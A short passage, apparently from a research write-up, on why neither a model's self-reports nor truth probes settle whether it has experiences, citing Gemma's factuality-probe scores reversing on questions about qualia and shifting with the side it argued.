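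Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, and we can't check its answer with a truth probe. Gemma's factuality scores reversed on questions including "Do you experience qualia?", and in the scripted argument they changed depending on which side the model was playing.
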